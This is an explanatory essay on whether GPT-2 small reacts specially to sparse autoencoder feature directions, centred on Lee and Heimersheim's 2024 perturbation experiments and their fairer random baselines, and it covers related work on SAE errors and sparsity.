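# Are sparse autoencoder directions special to GPT-2? Lee and Heimersheim's 2024 test

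## The case that models respond specially to sparse autoencoder directions

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that breaks a language model's internal activity into a large set of separate directions, many of which match concepts a person can recognise. Researchers disagree about whether the language model itself uses those directions. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, pushed the internal state of GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, along SAE directions and measured how much its predictions changed. Pushes along SAE directions changed the predictions more than pushes in purely random directions, but against a fairer comparison the results were mixed and depended on the type of autoencoder and how sparse it was.

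Earlier in 2024 the evidence had looked more favourable to SAEs, though with one awkward result in the middle of it.

### Activations and autoencoders

GPT-2 small processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector of 768 numbers. Each of the twelve layers computes something from this vector and adds the result to it, so the vector is a running sum of what the layers have contributed. This sum is called the residual stream, and its value at one layer for one token is called an activation. After the last layer, the model turns each token's final activation into a probability for every possible next token.

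Single numbers inside a network tend to be hard to interpret, because one neuron will often respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition. On this view the model keeps track of more properties of the text than it has dimensions (that the text is in French, say, or that a quotation is still open), and each property, or feature, has a direction in the space instead of a number of its own. Only 768 directions can be exactly perpendicular in 768 dimensions, but a far larger number can be nearly so. An activation x is then roughly a weighted sum:

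x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ(x) is how strongly that feature is present, and b is a constant offset. For any one token, nearly all the fᵢ are zero.

An SAE tries to recover such a sum from the activations alone. In the version that appears in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of informal notes from the company's interpretability team, it works in two steps:

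f(x) = ReLU(Wₑx + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d f(x) + b_d

The encoder turns the activation x into a long list of feature strengths, with ReLU setting every negative value to zero. The decoder multiplies each strength by its own column of W_d and adds the results to give x̂, the rebuilt activation. Those columns are the SAE feature directions. Training minimises the squared distance between x and x̂, plus a penalty equal to λ times the sum of the feature strengths.

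The penalty makes the autoencoder sparse, and L0, the average number of features active on a token, measures how sparse it is. Anthropic's team trained dictionaries of 131,072 features on the residual stream of a small four-layer transformer. With the penalty's weight, λ, at 2, L0 was about 82, and the rebuilt activations scored 96% on a standard measure of how much predictive performance survives when they replace the originals. Raising λ to 10 cut L0 to about 9, which makes the description easier to read, but lowered the score to 84%.

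This training objective doesn't take later layers into account. As Anthropic points out in the same notes, ordinary dictionary learning uses only activations and ignores the model's gradients and weights. So an SAE might well learn a direction for French because French text is common in the data and its activations cluster together, whether or not any later layer uses that direction. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, raised the worry that SAE features could be an illusion, reflecting the dataset rather than the model's computation.

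The fact that a person or an automated grader can name an SAE feature is weak evidence that the model uses it. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, proved that a sufficiently wide one-layer network with random weights already contains, in linearly readable form, the logical AND of every pair of its sparse, on-or-off inputs. A researcher with a linear probe would find these ANDs, even though the network was not trained to compute them and later layers need not use them. They therefore advised caution about how many SAE features a model actively uses. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that SAEs trained on randomly initialised transformers often get interpretability scores similar to those of SAEs trained on real ones.

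### The perturbation test

A more direct approach is to interfere with the model. Run GPT-2 small on some text as far as a chosen layer, and call a token's activation there x_base. Pick a direction d, a vector of length one, and a length α, and replace the activation with

x = x_base + αd

Then run the remaining layers as usual and compare the new next-token probabilities, Q, with the original ones, P. The customary measure of the difference is the KL divergence:

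KL(P ‖ Q) = Σₜ P(t) log(P(t) / Q(t))

The sum runs over all possible next tokens t, and it is zero only when the two sets of probabilities agree. If the model gives one token 90% and another 10% before the push, and 50% each after it, the KL divergence is about 0.37.

Lee and Heimersheim pushed activations at the input to layer 6, about halfway through the model. They used roughly 2 million tokens of web text, in 16,000 sequences of 128 tokens, pushed the activation at every position, and averaged the KL divergence over all positions. They raised the length of the push, α, from 0 to 101. The longest pushes exceeded the average distance between two real activations at that layer, which is about 82. Daniel Lee's LessWrong write-up (2024) of the same experiments also measures how far the activation at layer 11 moves. Lee found this measure better behaved than KL divergence because it grew in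 proportion to α for short pushes.

The method is attractive partly because it needs no labelled examples of a concept and no judgement about what a feature means. Its weakness is that a single curve of KL divergence against α means very little, because a long enough push in any direction will ruin the predictions. Researchers therefore have to choose another direction for comparison and check whether the curve for the SAE direction rises at a smaller α.

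The simplest choice is an isotropic random direction, which is equally likely to point any way in the space. Real activations, however, vary a great deal along some directions and hardly at all along others. A researcher can allow for this by drawing random vectors, called covariance-matched random activations, from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations.

### Why a true feature should stand out

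Why expect the model to care about direction at all, beyond the size of the push? The theoretical answer comes from Hänni and colleagues, and it starts from the price of superposition. Suppose a later layer detects feature k by taking the dot product of the activation with dₖ. If all the directions were perpendicular, this would return fₖ exactly. Since they are only nearly perpendicular, it returns (leaving out the offset b)

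dₖ · x = fₖ + Σⱼ≠ₖ fⱼ (dₖ · dⱼ)

and the sum on the right is interference from every other active feature. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√768, or 0.036. With fifty other features active at strength one, and overlaps of random sign, the interference comes to about 0.25. A feature that is absent from the text would then look a quarter present.

A single layer can tolerate interference between features, but a deep network computes new features from noisy readings of old ones at each layer. In the constructions that Hänni and colleagues studied, the error can grow exponentially with depth. They propose putting an error-correction layer after each computing layer. They proved that, in a space of d dimensions, such a layer can take in up to roughly d^1.5 on-or-off features and return them with less interference, provided the interference was small to begin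 with (around 1/√d, ignoring logarithmic factors). By alternating the two kinds of layer, a network can perform deep computations on many more features than it has dimensions. These theorems show what idealised networks could do. In June 2026, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* still described the existing evidence that language models compute this way as only theoretical.

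If a model does correct errors like this, perturbing its activations should reveal it. A very crude corrector would be a threshold that treats any reading below one half as zero. A push of length α in a random direction shifts each feature's reading by only about 0.036α. The thresholds remove these small changes, so the output barely moves until α is large. This range of pushes with little effect is called an activation plateau. A push along dₖ adds its whole length to the reading for feature k, so it crosses the threshold at α = 0.5, while a random push would need a length of about 14 to shift that reading as far. (The real contrast would be smaller, because among 20,000 features a few will lie fairly close to any random direction.) There should therefore be a plateau around each real activation, and a push along a true feature should leave it sooner than a random push does.

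Lawrence Chan, a co-author of the theory paper, commented under Heimersheim and Mendel's post that the same pattern should appear without any superposition. A model that gives correct answers should keep giving them when its input changes trivially, which suggests plateaus around real activations. And if the model reads information off along particular directions, then pushing along one of those will change the output more than pushing along a random direction that is nearly perpendicular to all of them. Heimersheim agreed that the experiments could not show whether superposition was present, but replied that Chan had described what to expect without explaining how the model does it. Heimersheim also mentioned a check that applied the push at the twelfth layer instead of the second. The difference between directions disappeared, so it does not arise merely from the final conversion of activations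 into probabilities.

I think — no matter which side has it right about superposition, the exchange leaves the test useful for SAEs.

Chan's account still requires the model to read some directions and ignore others. The dispute is over whether SAE directions are among those it reads.

### The experiments of 2024

The most direct evidence came from Jack Lindsey in Anthropic's April 2024 notes. Lindsey trained an SAE on the residual stream after the third layer of a four-layer transformer. For each SAE feature, Lindsey sampled cases where the feature was active and either set its strength to zero or doubled it. Lindsey then ran the rest of the model and recorded the average rise in its loss, or prediction error. In the formula above, setting feature i to zero subtracts fᵢdᵢ from the activation and doubling it adds fᵢdᵢ, so the two changes move the activation the same distance in opposite directions.

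Lindsey compared the damage with that from several controls. One was random perturbations, which Lindsey called arguably a weak baseline because an SAE learns to rebuild activations, so its directions probably concentrate in the dimensions that matter for the model, while much of isotropic noise lies in other dimensions. Lindsey therefore also tried a stronger baseline and more structured perturbations of matched size, though Lee and Heimersheim's summary mentions only the isotropic baseline. Lindsey concluded that models respond to SAE feature values significantly more than chance would predict, and that the directions are "high-leverage 'levers'" for influencing outputs.

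This is the strongest case for SAE directions. The SAE's training objective contains no term for next-token prediction, so if its directions have an unusually large effect on next-token prediction, the obvious explanation is that the SAE has found something the model uses. Still, Anthropic asked readers to treat the notes like a colleague's preliminary results at a lab meeting, and the transformer was tiny. Lee and Heimersheim also point out that setting a feature to zero had a much greater effect than doubling it, although both change the activation by the same amount along the same line. Removing something already present in the activation seems to do damage of its own, whatever the direction.

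Heimersheim and Mendel studied the question in GPT-2 small in July 2024, without using an SAE. They fed the model ten-token snippets of web text and altered the last token's activation at the input to the second layer. They first looked for plateaus, where changing the activation barely affects the output. When they rotated a real activation towards random ones while holding its length fixed, the KL divergence barely changed until the angle reached about 40°. When they started from a covariance-matched random activation instead, the output began to change immediately. Small disturbances appear to affect GPT-2 small's output much less around the activations it normally produces than elsewhere.

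They then started from real activations and varied the direction of the push. Because they had no known features to use, they used what they called "poor man's feature directions", each running from the starting activation towards another real one. If every activation contains about a hundred features, the difference between two of them should involve a couple of hundred, whereas a random push should involve the whole dictionary of perhaps 20,000. The theory therefore predicts that pushes towards real activations will leave the plateau earlier than random ones. They did: pushes towards another real activation changed the output at shorter lengths and smaller angles than pushes towards a covariance-matched random one. Lee and Heimersheim also mixed a real direction with two random ones in varying proportions, and the unmixed real direction needed the smallest push to reach a KL divergence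 of 0.5. This result is suggestive, but two random directions are a very small sample of a 768-dimensional space.

From there they conjectured that a push along one true feature would leave the plateau sooner still, which would let researchers find or check SAE directions by looking for peaks in sensitivity. They did not test this on SAEs. Heimersheim has since added a note to the post expressing less confidence in the result on directions, because a flaw in the baseline may explain much of the gap.

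In March 2024, Wes Gurnee tested how GPT-2 small's predictions change when its activations are replaced with an SAE's reconstructions. He compared each reconstruction x̂ with random points at the same distance ε from the original activation x. If the SAE had captured what matters and left out only noise, x̂ should have changed the model's predictions no more than a random point did, and perhaps less. Across 2 million tokens, replacing residual-stream activations with the SAE's reconstructions changed the predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as replacing them with random points, depending on the layer. Gurnee called the SAE's errors pathological, and Lee and Heimersheim write that the observation puzzled the interpretability community.

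Gurnee ruled out two simple explanations for the gap. SAE reconstructions tend to be slightly shorter than the original activations, but shortening the original by the same amount without changing its direction had almost no effect. The gap also didn't come only from errors building up across a passage. When Gurnee replaced the activation of a single token, the SAE reconstruction still did more than twice as much damage as a random point, on average. Individual reconstructions varied a good deal. Compared with 500 random points for the same token, some did a typical amount of damage and others did far more. The gap was much smaller for SAEs trained on the outputs of attention heads.

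Gurnee's puzzle could be evidence for or against SAE directions. The natural explanation is that SAEs leave out something the model needs. But if an SAE has found the right directions and only gets some of the strengths wrong, its error is a combination of a few true features. By the error-correction argument, such an error should do more harm than random noise of the same length, so the puzzle would count in favour of SAE directions. This second explanation fits less well with the reconstructions that did no unusual harm.

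Gurnee also suggested that the random points might simply be a bad comparison. If real activations occupied only 500 of a space's 1,000 dimensions and the model mostly ignored the rest, a random push of length ε would put, on average, half of its squared length where it has little effect. For small pushes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the length, so the random push would increase it about half as much as an equally long push within the occupied dimensions. This would produce a twofold gap even if there were no special features and nothing wrong with the SAE.

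The same arithmetic applies to SAE feature directions, because an SAE learns them from real activations and they will tend to lie where real activations lie. Features, reconstruction errors and differences between arbitrary activations could all beat isotropic noise simply by staying in the part of the space that activations occupy. Heimersheim and Mendel's covariance matching deals with this problem, but each of their directions subtracted the activation under test, which is a separate flaw. Later experiments, up to those of Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim in 2026, have revisited the question with other comparisons. All the findings of early 2024 depend on what counts as a fair random direction, which researchers had not yet agreed on.

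## The objection to the old comparisons, and a new baseline

In September 2024 Lee and Heimersheim argued on LessWrong that the earlier experiments had all used unfair comparisons, and proposed a replacement. They released a paper version in October and presented it at two workshops at that year's NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. One workshop was on attributing model behaviour and the other was on scientific methods for understanding neural networks. Daniel Lee, of Harvard Medical School, ran the experiments and wrote them up. Stefan Heimersheim, then at Apollo Research in London, advised him, and had himself run the July experiments they criticised.

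The text came from OpenWebText, a public imitation of the web pages OpenAI used to train GPT-2. Lee and Heimersheim chose the input to layer 6 because another group had already trained several kinds of SAE on it.

### Five directions

Every direction in the comparison except isotropic noise is one activation minus another. Lee and Heimersheim scale each difference to length one. Here, x_base is the activation being pushed, r is a real activation from elsewhere in the 2 million tokens, and c is a covariance-matched random activation ("cov-random").

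| Direction | Formula before scaling | Earlier use |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic random | g, equally likely to point any way | Lindsey, Gurnee |
| Cov-random difference | c − x_base | Heimersheim and Mendel |
| Real difference | r − x_base | Heimersheim and Mendel |
| Cov-random mixture | c₁ − c₂ | none |
| Real mixture | r₁ − r₂ | none |

Most of the length of isotropic noise lies in dimensions where real activations hardly vary. Suppose, for illustration, that activations have variance 9 along 77 of their 768 dimensions and variance 1 along the other 691. The high-variance dimensions then contribute 693 units of variance and the rest contribute 691, so a covariance-matched direction will have about half of its squared length in the high-variance dimensions. An isotropic direction will have only a tenth there. If only the high-variance dimensions affect the model's output, a short covariance-matched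 push will do about five times as much damage as an isotropic push of the same length.

The variance in GPT-2 small's activations is far more concentrated than that. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a single direction accounts for 97% of it one layer later.

Heimersheim and Mendel had allowed for uneven variance, but they always pushed the activation under test towards another one. This adds part of the target activation and removes part of the original.

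We can estimate how much it removes from an idealised case where all activations lie 58 from their mean, in perpendicular directions. Any two are then about 82 apart, which matches the average distance between real activations at layer 6. Let u be the original's deviation from the mean and v the target's. The difference direction is v − u, scaled to length one, and its cosine with u is −58/82, or about −0.71. A step of 40 therefore moves the activation 28 units back along u, which removes about half of the original deviation. A step of 82 removes all of it and lands on the target.

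A mixture direction comes from two unrelated activations, so on average it has no component along u. A step of 40 leaves u intact and adds 40 units in another direction.

The difference push replaces half of what distinguishes this token's activation from the average one, while the mixture push leaves that information in place and adds clutter. An SAE feature direction is a fixed vector that, like the mixture push, doesn't depend on x_base, so the mixture is the fairer comparison. Heimersheim and Mendel had already acknowledged in a footnote to their July post that a push towards another real activation should dampen the features already present, but they treated the dampening as slight.

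### The case for mixtures

Lee and Heimersheim justify their new baseline with the linear representation hypothesis, the assumption that an activation is roughly a constant offset plus a weighted sum of feature directions. Subtracting one real activation from another cancels the offset:

x₁ − x₂ ≈ Σᵢ [fᵢ(x₁) − fᵢ(x₂)] dᵢ

The remainder is a combination of true feature directions, so a researcher can push along them without first knowing what they are or trusting an SAE to have found them.

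The problem is that features active in x₂ but not in x₁ enter the sum with negative weights, and Lee and Heimersheim say they don't expect these "negative features" to be very meaningful to the model. In a difference direction, the negative weights fall on features that x_base contains, so the push reduces them. In a mixture, they mostly fall on features that x_base lacks, so the push drives those features below zero, which never happens in normal operation. If values below zero have no effect on the model, as with a simple threshold, about half of a mixture's squared length does nothing. A direction that raises a single feature could then beat a mixture partly because none of its length goes into negative features.

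The argument also fits real mixtures better than cov-random ones. A real mixture should involve only a couple of hundred features, but there is no reason to expect this of a cov-random mixture, which matches only the variances and correlations of real activations. Lee and Heimersheim nonetheless use the cov-random mixture as their main baseline. They list a better "positive" baseline, one that represents a true feature direction, as future work.

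### What happened to the earlier results

Difference directions changed the model's predictions more than mixture directions did, whether they were built from real or random activations. Lee and Heimersheim found the same order when they applied the push at layer 2, although the gap there was very small when they measured movement in the layer-11 activation instead of KL divergence. They connect this with the extra harm from setting features to zero in Lindsey's experiment.

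Cov-random mixtures also had a considerably larger effect than isotropic noise. This confirms the worry Lindsey and Gurnee had raised about their own baselines, because a cov-random mixture contains no information about features beyond the overall shape of the data. Lee and Heimersheim repeated these comparisons on 15 million tokens and got the same result. They caution that these results are averages. In individual curves, both mixtures still generally had a larger effect than isotropic noise, but the pattern was less clear.

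The comparison between real and random activations weakened the earlier work most. With difference directions, Lee and Heimersheim reproduced the July finding that pushes towards real activations had more effect than pushes towards random ones, but with mixtures the gap almost vanished. If error correction explained the July result, real mixtures should have kept a clear advantage, because they too concentrate on a few hundred features.

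Lee and Heimersheim conclude that subtracting the original activation probably influenced the July result. It isn't clear how, because both of the July directions subtract the original. The original may have made up a larger share of the real differences. Covariance matching gives real and random activations the same average squared length, but if a few real activations are very long, the typical real one must be shorter than the typical random one. In the idealised case above, placing the target 40 from the mean instead of 58 would change the cosine from −0.71 to −0.82, so a push of the same length would erase more of the original. Another possible explanation, which Lee and Heimersheim also raise, is that the negative features obscure a real difference between the two mixtures.

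In a September 2024 note on the July post, Heimersheim lowered his confidence only in its results on directions. The note doesn't apply to the plateaus around real activations, which came from an experiment that varied the starting point, not the kind of push.

### Gurnee's test again

Lee and Heimersheim repeated Gurnee's comparison of SAE reconstructions with isotropic noise, using the same SAEs, which Joseph Bloom had trained for every layer of the model. They also added points along the two mixture directions, at the same distance from the original activation.

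The SAE reconstructions still did more damage than isotropic noise at every layer. But the mixtures also did much more damage than isotropic noise, and their average KL divergence was generally close to that of the reconstructions. At layer 6, Lee and Heimersheim could also test SAEs of differing sparsity, and nearly all did about as much damage as the cov-random mixture. When they extended the error direction to other lengths, the curves for ordinary SAEs stayed near the cov-random mixture's, flat at first and then rising, with sparser SAEs somewhat higher.

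The match is much less consistent across layers. At some layers, the SAE reconstruction did more damage than the cov-random mixture, and at others it did less. Lee and Heimersheim could not explain this, but they suggested that the cause could be the baseline, the SAEs, or something peculiar to certain layers.

Delisle and Tan's result gives a reason to check the baseline. The single direction that dominates GPT-2's variance comes from massive activations, extremely large values at a few token positions. If the sample used to estimate the covariance includes them, most cov-random directions will have more than nine-tenths of their squared length along that one axis. SAE errors are almost perpendicular to it. In the SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained, less than 0.3% of the reconstruction error lay along the axis. The test would then compare errors with noise that points in a largely different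 direction. The size of this distortion could depend on the layer. In Pythia-1.4B, a different language model, the dominant direction carried 93–94% of the variance at two earlier layers but only 11% at the last.

Lee and Heimersheim's paper doesn't discuss massive activations. Their two mixtures behaved very similarly at layer 6, which is somewhat reassuring, since a real mixture would follow the dominant axis only when one of its two activations was massive. A direct check at the other layers would be worthwhile.

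### Is an ordinary error a harmless one?

By "no longer pathologically high", Lee and Heimersheim mean that SAE errors are not unusually damaging for their length when the comparison is limited to directions in which activations vary. This makes Gurnee's result much less puzzling. It also weakens the more hopeful interpretation that SAE errors do extra harm because they consist of a few true features with the wrong strengths, since there is now little extra harm to explain.

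However, matching the mixture baseline is a weak result for an SAE. An SAE that kept the information the model uses and discarded only irrelevant detail should do less damage than a mixture of the same length. The SAEs at layer 6 did not, perhaps unsurprisingly, since they were trained without regard to later layers.

An SAE error can do the same average damage as a mixture of two unrelated activations and still have a quite different structure. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025), in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a linear function of the original activation can predict about half of an SAE's error vector. The share ranged from 15% to 72%, depending on the SAE, while a mixture of two unrelated activations would score about zero. They worked with larger models, from the Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 families, fitting the function on 150,000 activations and testing it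 on another 97,000. The errors are probably predictable because the SAE consistently fails to reconstruct the same parts of the space.

Engels and colleagues then split each error into its predictable part and the rest, and added one part at a time back to the reconstruction in Gemma 2 9B. Each part restored lost performance roughly in proportion to its size. This fits the idea that the amount of error matters more than its kind, though the experiment compares the parts only with each other, not with random directions. In reviewing earlier work, Engels and colleagues write that Gurnee's effect "disappears" under the new baseline. Lee and Heimersheim made a weaker claim, since in some layers the reconstruction still did more damage than the cov-random mixture.

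Some evidence also suggests that SAE errors contain information the model uses. *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a LessWrong post from an AI Safety Camp project, examined how Gemma-2 2B chooses a verb form after phrases like "The girls that the assistants hate". The experimenters first reduced the model to the SAE features and errors that matter most for the task. Removing the residual-stream errors from this reduced model hurt its performance much more than removing the errors at the outputs of individual layer components. When the experimenters swapped in the errors from a prompt that called for the other verb form, the model shifted towards that form. The errors evidently carried information about the particular sentence that the SAE features had failed to capture.

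## How sparse autoencoder directions compared with the new baseline

Lee and Heimersheim next tested SAE feature directions by pushing layer 6 activations along the decoder vector of a random SAE feature and, as before, averaging the KL divergence over tokens. Each feature had to be alive, meaning that it activates on some text, but inactive in the sequence being tested. For example, if the text was a cake recipe, the feature might be one for legal citations.

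Lee and Heimersheim don't say why they used inactive features, but the choice makes the results easier to interpret. An inactive feature starts from zero at every token, whereas the effect of strengthening an active one may depend on how strong it already was. Inactive features also match the case in the threshold argument, where a feature's reading has to rise past a cutoff before later layers respond. In his LessWrong post, Daniel Lee mentions that active features generally gave the same pattern, but he doesn't show those results.

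Directions from every SAE changed the predictions more than isotropic directions did. This agrees with Lindsey's earlier finding, but cov-random mixtures, which contain no learned features, also had a larger effect than isotropic directions. Whether SAE directions had a larger or smaller effect than cov-random mixtures depended on the type of SAE and its L0. Within each of the three types that Lee and Heimersheim tried, directions from SAEs with a lower L0 had a larger effect.

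### Autoencoders trained on predictions

All three types of sparse autoencoder came from Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*. One was the ordinary kind, which they call local because it is trained using only activations from its own layer.

An end-to-end SAE has a different objective. During training, its rebuilt activation x̂ replaces x, the remaining layers of GPT-2 small run as usual with their weights frozen, and the SAE learns to minimise

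KL divergence between the original and the new predictions + sparsity penalty

This training objective doesn't require x̂ to resemble x, so the SAE could get the predictions right by making the later layers compute them in an unusual way. To discourage this, Braun and colleagues also trained a downstream variant, which adds a penalty for the squared distance between the new and original activations at all later layers.

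Braun and colleagues found an example of local training producing many features for information the model barely used. Just before layer 10, activations vary most along a single direction. The local SAE accurately rebuilt each activation's value along it. The downstream variant did so for the first token of a text, but elsewhere the correlation between the original and rebuilt values was only 0.26. When Braun and colleagues swapped in another token's value along this direction, leaving out first tokens, the KL divergence was just 0.01, less than for any of the other 29 leading directions of variation. The local SAE nevertheless had hundreds of features pointing away from this direction.

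End-to-end training gave much better results for the same number of active features. For L0 between 50 and 300, both new types raised the model's prediction loss by less than 45% as much as local SAEs did. These are some of the SAEs from layer 6, where GPT-2 small's own loss was 3.139:

| SAE type | L0 | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Local | 69.4 | 0.145 |
| Local | 42.8 | 0.228 |
| End-to-end | 39.7 | 0.099 |
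| End-to-end | 27.5 | 0.144 |
| Downstream variant | 36.8 | 0.125 |

If sensitivity to a direction shows how much the model uses it, end-to-end features should do well on the perturbation test, because they are trained almost entirely to preserve the model's predictions with as few features as possible.

Lee and Heimersheim compared one SAE of each type at similar sparsity: a local SAE with an L0 of 30.9, an end-to-end SAE with 27.5 and a downstream variant with 31.4. The end-to-end features had the smallest effect. Local features had a larger effect than the downstream variant's for short pushes, but this gap shrank as the pushes grew longer. The result surprised Lee and Heimersheim, who had expected end-to-end training to capture the features most important for prediction.

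### The reconstruction errors of end-to-end SAEs

The error curves for both types of end-to-end SAE were also odd. They stayed low until the push reached a length of about 50 and then rose sharply, whereas the local SAEs' error curves had stayed close to the cov-random mixture's.

Training should produce the low part, since end-to-end SAEs learn an x̂ that preserves the predictions, even if it is far from x. Lee and Heimersheim don't explain the sharp rise, but measurements by Braun and colleagues suggest a cause. Excluding the first token, the end-to-end SAE's reconstructions at layer 6 averaged 0.31 of the original activation's length, compared with 0.56 for the downstream variant and 0.92 for the local SAE. This shrinkage does little harm because each later layer rescales the activation before using it.

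If an activation has length 72, a reconstruction with 0.31 of that length is at least 50 away, and most of the push towards it simply shrinks the original. After a push of about 50, little of the original remains. The rescaling magnifies whatever is left, including any error in its direction, and a still longer push would reverse the activation's direction. The predictions could easily collapse at a push length of about 50. This explanation is a guess and needs to be checked against the actual error lengths.

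The comparison with mixtures is also less fair for end-to-end SAEs. On average, going from the original activation to the reconstruction subtracts at least 69% of that activation, so the SAE's error resembles the old difference directions more than the mixtures.

The effect of L0 on these error curves is unclear. The paper says it reverses between short and long pushes for the end-to-end types, but then reports larger effects at lower L0 both for pushes shorter than 50, with two exceptions, and for pushes longer than 70. According to Daniel Lee's post, the reversal disappears for end-to-end SAEs when the effect is measured by how far the layer-11 activation moves. Lee suspects that the reversal comes from training these SAEs to minimise KL divergence, which is also what the test measures.

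### Why would sparser SAEs do better?

The hopeful explanation is that a sparser SAE finds directions that the model uses more. With only thirty active features per token, it may have to keep the important ones. The pattern appears in all three types, which gives this explanation some support.

Later work on sparsity makes it less convincing. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, trained SAEs on artificial activations built from known features. One experiment used 50 true features, with an average of 11 active at a time. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered them all. With an L0 of 5, every SAE feature became a blend of several true ones that tend to occur together. Training to reduce error leads to this blending, because the blended features gave a mean squared error of 2.73, while the correct features under the same limit gave 4.88.

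They then trained SAEs on two real models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, and found that features were most useful for detecting known concepts at an L0 of around 200. Nobody knows the right value for the smaller GPT-2 small. But if Heimersheim and Mendel's rough figure of a hundred features per activation is close to correct, an SAE with an L0 of 30 is too sparse, and its directions are probably blends of several features.

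It is unclear why a blend would have a larger effect than a pure feature, since by the error-correction argument it should have a smaller one. Daniel Lee's post gives another possible explanation that the paper leaves out, which is that the directions of sparser SAEs may line up better with the directions along which activations vary most. Blending correlated features would produce this alignment. If two features have perpendicular directions, variance 1 each and correlation ρ, the variance is 1 along either feature but 1 + ρ along the direction halfway between them.

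Three other findings fit this explanation:

- Braun and colleagues found that within each type of SAE, dictionaries with fewer live features had directions closer to one another. The sparser SAEs in their tables generally had fewer live features.
- Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw the same crowding in both of their real models when L0 was very low.
- At GPT-2's middle layer, Delisle and Tan added a penalty on feature strengths, the kind that makes Braun's SAEs sparse, to an SAE with a fixed limit on active features. The number of features with between 1% and 30% of their squared length along the dominant direction rose from 65 to 1,307, in a dictionary of 3,072.

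High variance doesn't guarantee a large effect, though. The direction that Braun and colleagues examined before layer 10 had the highest variance but little effect. They also cite an earlier experiment by Cunningham and colleagues, in which changes along SAE features altered a model's predictions more than changes along its main directions of variation. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim later looked for specially treated directions in Gemma-2-9B, the leading directions of variation did no better than random ones.

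I expect variance to explain a good part of the L0 effect, but the published results don't show how much. The obvious test would compare each SAE direction with random directions along which activations vary by the same amount. The cov-random mixture matches the data as a whole, so it can't correct for differences between SAEs.

### Why did end-to-end features do worse?

Lee and Heimersheim suggest that end-to-end features are more isotropic, meaning that they are spread more evenly through the space. If so, more of each push would go into dimensions that activations rarely occupy. The LessWrong post goes further, suggesting that end-to-end SAEs preserve the predictions by exploiting space outside the usual range of activations. *Features that Make a Difference* (Olmo, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) repeats this hypothesis when describing earlier work but doesn't test it.

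The evidence for it comes from how features cluster. Braun and colleagues measured each feature's cosine similarity with its nearest neighbour in the same dictionary. On average, it was 0.166 higher for the local SAE than for the end-to-end one, and 0.04 higher than for the downstream variant. The SAEs fall in the same order when ranked by the effects of short pushes, but three SAEs are too few for the match to mean much. The measurement also shows only that end-to-end features lie further from one another, not where they lie relative to real activations.

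A stronger reason to doubt end-to-end features is that they changed between training runs. When Braun and colleagues retrained with a different random seed, the local SAE and the downstream variant found similar features again, but the end-to-end SAE found quite different ones. The end-to-end SAE also pushed the model's activations at later layers much further from their original values. Apparently many different dictionaries can preserve GPT-2 small's predictions, so they can't all be the list of features the model uses.

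Lee and Heimersheim matched the SAEs on L0, which they acknowledge may be unfair. An end-to-end SAE with an L0 of 27.5 preserves predictions as well as a local SAE with an L0 of 69.4. Matching on performance would have meant comparing the end-to-end SAE with a denser local SAE, whose directions have a smaller effect, and the gap would have narrowed and might have closed. Neither way of matching is clearly right, so the ranking of SAE types is less certain than the effect of L0 within each type.

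Training SAEs with information about later layers doesn't necessarily produce weak directions. Olmo and colleagues trained SAEs at layer 7 of GPT-2 small to reconstruct activations as usual, but let the gradient of the model's loss influence which features could be active. They pushed activations along the resulting directions in arbitrary contexts. The tokens most associated with each feature gained, on average, more than five times as much probability as with a comparable ordinary SAE, while other tokens gained less.

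### How much can the average show?

That last experiment points to a limitation of KL divergence, which adds up every change in the predictions, whether or not the change makes sense. A push along a feature for legal citations should make words like "plaintiff" more likely. A direction that does this and changes little else could have a lower KL divergence, and so rank lower in the perturbation test, than one that scrambles the predictions.

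Averaging over tokens loses more information. Olmo and colleagues found that the effect of a push can vary by up to a factor of a thousand depending on its direction, so a few cases can dominate the mean. If 1% of pushes give a KL divergence of 5 and the rest give 0.01, the mean is about 0.06, the same as if every push gave 0.06. Lee and Heimersheim acknowledge that the mean may also hide important differences in the shape of the curves.

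The shape matters because the theory makes a prediction about it. Suppose an activation 58 from the mean consists of a hundred equally strong features in perpendicular directions. Each feature has a strength of 5.8, so a cutoff at half strength would be 2.9. A push along one absent feature would cross its cutoff at a length of 2.9. A push along a mixture of two such activations would spread its length over about two hundred features, shifting each by 0.07 times that length, so it would cross no cutoffs until the length reached about 41. Roughly a hundred irrelevant features would then switch on together.

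On this account, a true feature should easily beat a mixture of true features for short pushes but could lose badly to it for long ones. The post's detailed comparison uses lengths of 20, 40 and 61, which run from well inside the range where a single feature should win to well beyond it. Recording the length at which each individual curve leaves its plateau would test the theory better.

The baseline may also behave differently for very small pushes. Olmo and colleagues measured how fast GPT-2's loss changes as an activation starts to move. From layer 3 onwards, the loss changed significantly faster along differences between real activations than along covariance-adjusted random directions. This makes it harder to treat the cov-random mixture as a neutral standard for changes that don't affect the model. It doesn't contradict the nearly equal results for real and cov-random mixtures, because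 those came from longer pushes and a different measure.

Lee and Heimersheim tested feature directions in only one layer of one small model, although Braun and colleagues had also released SAEs for layers 2 and 10. How SAE errors compared with the mixtures had already varied by layer, so the feature results might vary too.

The paper shows that SAE directions have no consistent advantage over random directions that share the overall spread of GPT-2 small's activations. This removes much of the support that SAE directions had seemed to get from comparisons with isotropic noise. It doesn't show that SAE directions are not features, because a true feature could fail to stand out in an average of this kind, particularly when the pushes are long.

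## Later tests, and the wider dispute over sparse autoencoders

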